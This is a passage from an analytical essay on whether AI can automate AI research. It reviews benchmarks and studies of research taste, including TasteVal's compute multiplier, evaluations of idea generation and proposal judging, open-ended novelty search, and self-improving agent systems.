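This approach is harder to apply to large models because it needs many cheap attempts. METR points out that researchers may not know how well a new training method works on a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on it. An agent can't run that test 700 times in two days, so it has to search on small models and then judge which gains will carry over to larger ones. No quick score exists for that judgment. Improvements to post-training or to a finished model's speed are often cheaper to check at full size.

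### How much generality this work needs

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little headway on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. AI can therefore do the engineering in a research project while failing at other parts of it, which counts against the broadest form of the objection, that every part of AI research needs near-general intelligence.

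Claude and GPT's skill at improving a score is weaker evidence that a narrow system could do this work. Both are general-purpose models that companies also sell for law, accounting and office work, and nobody knows how much of this skill depends on that breadth. Training a model on generated research tasks could help settle this if researchers also measured whether it got better at anything else.

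Even on a task with a clear score, Zhou and colleagues' agents had few ideas of their own. Within an hour, all four had built their training data around the same public collection of worked solutions. They later tried alternatives but dropped each after one round. In 500 jobs, they never compared two data sources with everything else held equal.

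## Designing experiments and interpreting results

Comparing two data sources fairly requires two training runs that differ only in their data, and each run occupies chips that could have tested another idea. An agent can make hundreds of useless attempts when a run takes two minutes, but not when testing one idea costs millions of dollars.

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a month and a list of 200 ideas, four of which would work. If it picks ideas at random, it will find two of the four in the first month, on average. It could find all four by doubling its chips and testing the whole list, but judgment good enough to rule out 100 of the ideas that wouldn't work would achieve the same result with the chips it already has.

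By the same reasoning, running more AI researchers would help only so much, since millions of copies that chose experiments badly would mostly be waiting for the same chips. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) cites the scenario *AI 2027*, which predicted that limited hardware and slow experiments would bring sharply diminishing returns unless AI got better at selecting experiments.

Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to pick problems worth solving, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Mahajan and colleagues call the last two skills "tactical taste". A researcher needs both even when someone else has chosen the problem.

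OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports a survey that asked the company's researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30%. If a team would do equally well with agents and 70% of its chips as with all of them and no agents, the agents make each chip worth roughly 1.4 times as much (1 ÷ 0.7). However, agents save researchers a lot of coding as well as helping them choose experiments, so the survey doesn't isolate the value of judgment.

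### Separating judgment from coding

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures judgment by dividing the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, proposes experiments and interprets the results. The Coder writes the code, runs it and sends back a report. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so the tested models' coding skill can't affect the result.

In a run, the Researcher reads the task and describes an experiment in ordinary language. A monitoring model rejects the description if it prescribes code, or if it is so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The Coder then carries out the experiment while the Researcher watches the measurements and can cancel it at any time. The Coder reports the results without explanations or suggestions, and a second monitor checks this. The Researcher reads the report and designs the next experiment.

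The Researcher has 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and 120 hours of total time. Only hours when the chip is busy count against the 40, so the time a model spends reasoning between experiments counts only against the 120. The model receives each submission's score on a validation set, but its final result is the score on a hidden test set.

The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions don't end up in the training data of future models, but they published one that they didn't use. In it, the Researcher chooses 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The Coder trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average error across the nine languages, weighted equally.

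The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. An equal share for each language is about 55 million tokens, so the Zulu text would have to appear between four and five times. The Researcher must find out whether so much repetition still helps, whether some languages need less than an equal share, and how strictly to filter out menus, spam and bad translations. These choices affect one another, and 40 hours isn't enough to test every combination.

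For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert had the same Coder and budget as the models. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the subject beforehand, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

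The baseline is harder to beat than a typical expert because a model's average over six attempts is compared with the best of about three specialists on each task (24 people across eight tasks).

### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn express judgment as a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip hours the experts needed to reach a score ÷ chip hours the model needed to reach it

Suppose the best expert finishes a task with a certain score after 40 hours, and a model reaches that score after 20. The model's multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model instead finishes its 40-hour budget with a score that the expert passed after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. Both comparisons use the final score of whichever did worse, because both the expert and the model reached it.

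The averages are geometric, so a model that is four times better on one task (a multiplier of 4) and four times worse on another (0.25) averages 1. An ordinary average would make it look more than twice as good overall.

Once a model has passed the experts' best score, comparing it directly with the experts shows how soon it passed that score but not how much further it went. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result into expert units, much as one can convert yen to euros through dollars. They do the same for the oldest models, using GPT-4. The conversion adds some uncertainty, but the recent trend looks much the same when they compare every model directly with the experts.

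A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip. It doesn't mean that one chip could replace two working side by side. In a long run, each experiment can build on the last, whereas experiments that run side by side have to be planned before any of their results are known.

### What TasteVal found

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, and the table shows a selection of them. In the last column, a weak starting solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1, regardless of how many hours either took.

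| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best human experts | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
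| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only one of these models whose whole interval lies above 1, but it could be anywhere from slightly better than the experts at this kind of work to more than four times better. The interval is wide because a model's multiplier often differs enormously from task to task, so the average depends heavily on which eight tasks Jaffe and Sherburn wrote.

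An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the Coder and the chip, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123. Cheating doesn't seem to explain the result. An AI auditor checked every run for rule-breaking and found none in the four leading models' final submissions.

The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. But final scores have shown no such acceleration, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period.

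The two trends can differ this much because improvement usually slows during a run. If an expert needs the last 20 hours to raise a score by a few per cent, a model that is only a few per cent better can save most of that time. Opus 5.5, for example, has a multiplier of 2.3 but a final score only 14% above the experts'.

A company that is short of chips does benefit from the saved hours. But the claim that AI's experimental judgment doubles every three months is about how quickly models reach a given result. The results themselves are improving about five times more slowly. The faster trend is also based on only about nine months of releases, during which the multiplier rose from 0.28 to 2.30, or roughly three doublings.

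### Does splitting the work distort the result?

One of Owen's interviewees doubted that coding can be separated from the rest of research. If AI can't separate them either, a Researcher that never sees the code should do worse than one that writes it.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having Opus 4.8 both direct the work and carry it out. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate copy of itself, a difference well within the margin of error. Working alone, the model did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often.

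TasteVal didn't repeat this test with people. The experts may have lost more than the models did by not working in the code themselves, since many researchers are used to doing so. They also had more trouble describing experiments precisely. The monitor rejected between five and six of an expert's proposals per run, mostly for leaving out details, but fewer than one of Opus 5.5's. Rejected proposals used no chip time, and the experts improved with practice, so the rejections probably didn't hurt their results much. Still, the people in TasteVal had to learn an unfamiliar way of working, while the models were already good at writing instructions for other models.

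### How the experts' methods differed

The strongest experts began by running the same training recipe more than once to see how much the score varied by chance. They later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that determines the random choices in a training run), so it was more likely to mistake chance variation for real improvement.

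Experts also typically changed one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into each experiment and so rarely dropped an idea midway. The experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt and cancelled five. Fable 5.1 proposed 24 and cancelled fewer than one on average, and when it did cancel, the reason was usually a bug. An expert who sees after an hour that an idea is failing can spend the remaining hours on something else.

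Fable 5.1 still had a higher multiplier than the experts, which is a little surprising. This may be partly because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks whose scoring has little noise, so careless statistics do less harm than they would in messier research. The harm could be much greater if a laboratory relied on a wrong conclusion in its next large training run.

Some of these habits seem to improve when a model thinks more. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early, and it searched the literature more widely. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and its total cost by 53%, although the interval for the gain (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement. If the gain is real,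 a company can partly make up for a shortage of chips for experiments by spending more on thinking.

Newer models are also better at using a long budget. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after the first 30 chip hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. In RE-Bench, experts beat agents under long time limits. Jaffe and Sherburn saw no clear sign that experts would outperform agents again with a longer budget, but they didn't test one.

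### Working without a score

In the main test, the Researcher can find out within minutes how good a submission is. In frontier research, people often have to devise their own measure of progress, and that measure may be misleading. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher had no validation data and never saw a score. The Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated.

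On the ordinary versions of those four tasks, Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 1.12 (the 1.29 in the table covers all eight tasks). Without the score, its multiplier fell to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

Both multipliers roughly halved when the score was hidden, but neither drop is statistically significant. Opus 5.0 kept an estimated 49% of its multiplier, with a 95% interval from 19% to 104%. The interval includes 100%, so hiding the score may have made no difference. It is wide because there are only four tasks and the models' results vary greatly across tasks.

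Such a drop is to be expected, though, and both models showed it. If it is real, it sets progress back by only about three months at the recent pace, because halving the multiplier cancels one doubling. The experts also had the score when they set the baseline, so 0.54 probably understates how Opus 5.0 would compare with people working without one.

Without the score, both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly. Making a good substitute for a missing measure is a large part of research judgment, and the newer model seems better at it.

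### Predicting what an experiment will show

A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether a model could make such predictions, using 1,173 experiments from 120 runs. They gave the model the task, a description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments from the same run with their scores, then asked it to predict the experiment's score.

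Jaffe and Sherburn measured each error relative to how much scores had been changing in that run. If scores had typically moved by 0.02 from one experiment to the next, a prediction that missed by 0.01 had an error of 0.5. Guessing that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.608. No predictor could reach zero error, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores when repeated. They ran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that chance accounts for an error of at least 0.211.

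The best models have closed about half the gap between these two figures, with an average error of roughly 0.41. Progress has been slow, at about 0.05 a year. If this pace continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

Better prediction therefore probably doesn't explain why compute multipliers started doubling every three months. Instead, the models may have become better at proposing experiments or learning from their results. But a small gain in prediction might still save a lot of compute if it prevents a few long, pointless runs.

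### From one chip to a laboratory

The tasks in TasteVal are less tidy than those in many earlier tests, but they leave out several things that make frontier research hard. The Researcher doesn't have to choose the problem or coordinate with anyone, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. The results also don't depend on new ideas, since Jaffe and Sherburn found no ideas without a precedent in the literature.

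TasteVal's most important omission is probably scale. A Researcher in TasteVal can train the final version of its model and see how well it does, so it never has to judge whether a gain on a small model will carry over to a large one. TasteVal therefore doesn't test whether a Researcher would have predicted, for example, that the gains from Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment would vanish in a production model.

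These gaps matter for forecasts based on the trend. Jaffe and Sherburn put their figures into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI research might speed up. The model's median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues, that it holds in frontier laboratories, and that models get better at choosing problems as fast as they get better at designing experiments. TasteVal provides no evidence for the last two assumptions.

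Reports from inside OpenAI are less favourable to AI than TasteVal. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) stated that people still "judge which ideas and results to pursue". TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported the company's November figures, in which agents had a 58% success rate on analytical assignments. Researchers still found them weak at planning experiments and at research judgment more generally.

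This is compatible with TasteVal, because OpenAI's researchers have to judge messier results from much larger systems. The 58% success rate is also hard to interpret without a figure for people on the same assignments. TasteVal includes a human comparison, but in a less realistic setting. Together, the results suggest that AI can match experts at designing experiments when the goal is clear and experiments are cheap to run, but is less reliable otherwise.

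How the models acquired this skill matters for the objection that AI research needs near-general intelligence. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that laboratories may not yet be training for it directly. If so, the skill has improved as a by-product of more general progress, which would fit the version of the objection about timing.

But a laboratory could train for it by having a model practise predicting the results of the laboratory's own past experiments from their descriptions. How much this would help depends on how far research taste carries over to new problems and how quickly it goes out of date as the field moves on, a question raised in *Research is exploration*. A company could train a fairly narrow model to have excellent judgment about AI research this way, but only if old experiments remain a good guide. TasteVal's tasks were new to the models, so their skill does carry over to unfamiliar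 problems of that size.

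## Choosing problems and approaches

In TasteVal, the model works on a problem that someone else has chosen. Researchers at a laboratory also have to decide which problem to spend the next few months on and which approach to try. Critics who grant that AI can do most of the research, but say it can't do the few hardest tasks, are usually thinking of these decisions.

It is hard to test whether AI can choose research problems and approaches well, because the results come late and experts can't reliably score the choices in the meantime. In 2014, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but they disagreed enough to surprise the field. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, found that among papers with high review scores, the score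 was a poor guide to later citations.

Those reviewers had finished papers in front of them, and an idea that nobody has tried is harder to judge. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed experts pairs of ideas with the same goal, such as two ways to get around a model's safety training, and asked which had worked better in experiments. The majority vote of five experts was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, about the same as chance. But the experts spent only nine minutes on each pair, and they would presumably think longer about their own next project.

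### Proxies for the worth of a direction

Since nobody can measure the worth of a direction directly, researchers use proxies:

| Proxy | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert preference | Which proposal experienced researchers like better | Whether the project would work |
| Later publication | Which problems and approaches people pursued | Good ideas nobody pursued, and failures nobody published |
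| Citations | Which papers other researchers used or mentioned | Secret work at companies, and good work on unfashionable topics |
| Experimental results | Which of two approaches scored higher | Whether the problem was worth solving |

Citations are the easiest to collect in bulk. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with far more citations than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The trained model did equally well on papers published after its training data ended. Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, predicted five-year citation counts from the same information plus the publication date. For papers from 2021, the predicted and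 actual rankings had a correlation of 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match.

These figures probably overstate how well a model could choose a project, because an abstract usually reports what the project found. TastyBench, by Mahajan and colleagues, ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations, then gave models only a description of each paper's core idea, without the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all poor at predicting the ranking. Such a small sample from one subject is weak evidence about research taste in general, but it suggests that the task is much harder for models when they aren't given the results.

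### Ideas before and after people tried them

The best evidence on expert preference comes from two studies of an older model. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 researchers each write an idea for a project on prompting language models, and had an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ideas on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing who had written what. They rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel and slightly less feasible than the researchers' ideas. The agent produced 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 5% were left after near-duplicates were removed.

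In a follow-up study, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out these ideas. Each received an idea at random, 24 of them from the AI and 19 from people, and spent about 100 hours on experiments and a short paper. A group of 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews. The average scores, out of 10, were:

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
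|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, before | 5.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas, before | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI's ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects this final difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI's ideas, but not that those ideas were worse than the human ones.

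Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so these scores are out of date. The more lasting finding is that an idea's score before the experiments was mostly a weak predictor of its score afterwards, which is a reason for caution about any test that relies on experts' opinions of untried proposals.

### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, used later publication as their proxy. They gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write proposals based on it. They compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers published in those areas between January and August 2026. The areas were machine learning systems (making models cheaper to train and run), code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research.

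Each agent had 20 steps to search the literature and write one proposal. Some chose their own direction, while others received a topic, a map of what the field was working on, or access to other agents' proposals.

Zhong and colleagues compare the citations of a proposal and a published paper by dividing the number of papers both cite by the number at least one cites. If each cites 20 papers and they share five, the score is 5 ÷ 35, or 14%. They find the closest published paper for every proposal and the closest proposal for every published paper, then combine the two averages, so a group of agents can't get a high score by covering only one part of the field.

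To compare ideas, a language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then checks each published paper's summary against those of the five most similar proposals. Rarer matches count for more, so each heading is weighted by −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the share of published papers that match another published paper under that heading. Among papers on machine learning systems, 28% share their problem with another paper and 4% share their approach, so the weights are 1.8 for problem and 4.6 for approach.

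Published papers don't match one another very closely either. Papers on machine learning systems score 21% on citations and 14% on ideas when compared with each other. Zhong and colleagues call this the human level. Across all areas, the agents reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas.

The next table breaks down the idea scores in machine learning systems for two models that received a topic. Each figure is the share of published papers that matched at least one proposal or, in the top row, another published paper.

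| | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

Both models come closer to people on what to study and why than on how to study it. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness is turning a recognised problem into a concrete approach. The pattern is clear for DeepSeek, but with all four areas combined, Llama is at roughly a third of the human level under every heading.

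One of their examples concerns models that contain many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few at a time. Fetching an expert that isn't already in fast memory causes a delay. A 2026 paper retrained the part of the model that selects experts to favour recently used ones. An agent running on Qwen3.8-27B instead proposed leaving the model unchanged and adding software to predict which experts it will need, which is not obviously a worse approach. Another agent running on Qwen3.8-27B proposed the retraining.

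### Whether matching people is the right standard

The human level isn't a fair target for the agents. People who published in August 2026 could read papers from that spring, while the agents' literature stopped in December. Each published paper also had thousands of others it could match, while a proposal had only the roughly 300 in a typical group of agents. To test the effect of numbers, Zhong and colleagues enlarged some groups until they had as many proposals as there were published papers. The scores rose slowly and plateaued far below the human level, so the shortage of proposals explains only a small part of the gap.

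The six models were Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon. Llama 4 Scout dates from April 2025, and several of the others are small or inexpensive. None is a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results can't show how well the best models choose approaches.

Zhong and colleagues say that a close match doesn't imply good research. They count weak papers as records of human choice just as much as strong ones. A laboratory would also gain little from an AI that only proposed what other people were about to do. But if an agent's ideas almost never resemble anything that thousands of researchers pursued, that raises the question of whether it has found overlooked opportunities or just has bad ideas.

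To find out, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers assess 96 proposals and 96 published papers without being told which were which. Each document received two reviews. The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Presentation | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 62.5 | 75.4 | 70.7 | 49.5 |
| AI proposals, average | 58.2 | 63.8 | 50.4 | 38.5 |
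| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.0 | 67.2 | 61.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30.2 | 55.5 | 35.9 | 22.5 |

Llama's proposals matched more human ideas than any other model's but received the worst reviews, while DeepSeek's matched very few but were rated almost as highly as the published papers. This is a serious problem for using matches to measure taste. One possible explanation is that vague proposals match more easily, since the matching model was instructed to ignore differences in level of detail.

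Proposals that matched no published paper had lower expected success than those that matched one (46.6 compared with 54.2), but their overall ratings were nearly the same (37.9 compared with 39.2). On average, then, the unmatched proposals weren't overlooked opportunities.

The gap in expected success is also hard to interpret. Reviewers saw each document's abstract, and a finished paper's abstract often reveals that the method worked. People also abandon many ideas before publication, so the study compared untested proposals with projects that survived. The blinding did not work well either. Reviewers correctly identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated and could have marked them down for that reason alone, though they also mistook 39% of the published papers for AI work.

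### Judging other people's proposals

A model that is poor at coming up with approaches could still be useful if it could pick the best one from a list. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this for AI safety research in a project at Anthropic. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why defences that do well in tests fail against real attacks. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores.

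The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues drew scores from the two researchers who hadn't taken part in the first researcher's discussion. These scores agreed with the correct answer 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

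Most models did no better than chance, and the lowest score was about 41%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to 50%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which did well in TasteVal, weren't tested.

Fable 5 may have struggled mainly with the instructions. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score of 60% implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs when Baig and colleagues hid the question.

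The labels are also open to criticism. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion, and the 77% applies to pairs selected for confident, strongly differing scores after discussion. The models had no discussion, so the result is better described as models doing worse than pairs of researchers who had talked a proposal over, in cases where one of the researchers was sure. Even these researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

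Nobody carried out the proposals either, so TASTE can't show whether the researchers or the models were right. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about what would work, 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable, and 17% to somebody misreading the text. Experiments could settle the disagreements about what would work, but not those about value.

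### Ability, experience or feedback

If models choose problems and approaches badly because they lack general ability, critics have a strong argument that the hardest part of AI research must wait for general AI. But a laboratory could supply feedback on which ideas worked, if that is mainly what the models lack.

Wen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. Without special training, GPT-4.1 picked the better of two ideas 51.9% of the time. After training on 6,000 pairs from older papers, it scored 77% on newer ones, with help from a system that searched earlier literature. It scored 64.4% on the 45 pairs that the experts had judged poorly, but its lead over them was only seven pairs. Part of the gain from training may come from greater consistency, since the researchers counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the ideas. Still, the model seems to have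 learned a good deal about which approaches work from feedback about past results.

General ability matters too. The same training raised the score of GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from better reasoning and more recent knowledge of the field. But GPT-4.1 is far from able to do most paid work, so a model can learn this much about choosing approaches while falling well short of near-general intelligence.

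Experience is harder to separate from feedback, because a researcher's experience consists largely of seeing which projects succeed or fail. Published papers are a poor substitute because they leave out most of the failures, which a laboratory's own records would include.

The gap in choosing an approach to a known problem therefore seems to come mostly from missing feedback. The evidence for this explanation is much weaker when it comes to choosing the problem itself. In Wen and colleagues' pairs, both ideas had the same goal and an experiment had shown which was better. A laboratory makes many such choices, but it chooses problems far less often and seldom tries the ones it rejects. Training on expert preferences might help, but when Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' ratings, some models improved and others didn't. The models often learned only which techniques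 a particular researcher liked. The available tests can't rule out that choosing problems better requires more general ability.

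## Open-ended exploration and new ideas

Aiming straight at the solution to a problem isn't always the best way to find it. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that the steps towards an ambitious goal often look nothing like the goal. Early computers depended on vacuum tubes, for example, but the engineers who developed the tubes weren't trying to build a computer. If this is how AI research advances, an AI that only tries to raise a score will miss the most important discoveries.

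### The deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley tested their argument on a simulated robot in a maze. An evolutionary algorithm made random changes to the robot's controller, tried out each version, and bred the next generation from the best ones. Normally, the algorithm would rank robots by how close they ended up to the goal. But this maze had a dead end right next to the goal, separated from it by a wall, so robots that went into the dead end scored well. The real route first led away from the goal, so robots that set off along it scored badly and died out.

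Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal. It scores a robot by how far it ends up from the nearest final positions of other robots, including an archive of earlier positions. The first robot to enter the dead end gets a high score, but after many have ended up there, the next gets almost nothing. Robots that reach new places have more offspring, so the search spreads through the maze until one happens to reach the goal. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while the search that rewarded closeness to the goal succeeded in three.

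Novelty alone isn't enough, though. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall so that robots could wander outside, novelty search usually failed too. AI research is more like the open maze, since there are endless untried ways to train a model and most are useless.

### A definition of open-endedness

Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and interesting things without a fixed goal. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, made this precise by adding an observer who watches a system's output and tries to predict what comes next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item number T after seeing the first t items, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable:

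- Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a later item T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Suppose the system designs aircraft. Novelty means that an observer who has studied ten designs will always find some later design harder to predict than the ones before it. Learnability means that the observer would predict the twentieth design better after studying fifteen designs than after studying ten.

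A television showing static fails the first test, because once the observer has learned what static looks like, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to random, unrelated channels fails the second, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. The result also depends on the observer. A mouse could learn nothing from the aircraft designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them.

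Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human players. As it trained, it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. But AlphaGo can only play Go, so a system can be open-ended without being general. This weakens the objection that open-ended exploration by itself requires near-general intelligence.

But AlphaGo's example doesn't carry over easily to research. The rules of Go limit what the program can try and determine who won. Hughes and colleagues note that this kind of training can't by itself produce science that combines insights from different fields. They also argued in 2024 that the language models of the time weren't open-ended, and that training on ever larger fixed collections of text was unlikely to change that.

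### How AI systems search for better programs

Several AI systems combine a language model with an archive like the one in novelty search. The model proposes a change to a program, a test scores the new version, and the archive stores it. Later proposals can build on many stored versions, so the search can keep pursuing a promising approach even when another scores higher.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, gives a Gemini model some earlier programs with their scores and asks for an improvement. According to Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Google reported that AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, and that a better way of scheduling jobs recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. The faster code cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. People chose these problems and wrote the programs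 that scored the solutions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same kind of search to an agent's own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin version tests its changes instead. It picks a coding agent from its archive, has the agent modify its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. The agents' improvements included better tools for editing files, and their score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%.

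The language model inside these agents stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from the scaffold, the software around the model. People supplied the tests and set the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) acknowledges that the system couldn't change those rules.

Its successors relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. This addresses the deceptive maze problem, since an agent with a mediocre score may be a better starting point than the current leader. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another successor, Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

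TTT-Discover, from January 2026, instead keeps training the language model while it works on a problem. Cunningham and Shetty report that it made a piece of code used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, over 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who set the task said its strategy was similar to the best human ones "but executed better". METR warns that published results like these are biased towards successes and hard to compare with human effort.

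An archive also helps only if the model puts different things into it. *IDE AAAgent* (2026) finds that systems for generating research ideas often return to the same few concepts in slightly different words. It addresses this by searching for quality and variety together, instead of developing each idea separately. Zhou and colleagues' agents had a similar problem when they all settled on the same training data.

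### Where past gains came from

Whether AI must have new ideas to automate AI research depends partly on how much the field has relied on them. One study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to find out which improvements were responsible.

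Researchers replaced individual components of small models with older ones and measured how much more computing power the models needed to reach the same error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to today's standard architecture, improved efficiency only 7.9-fold.

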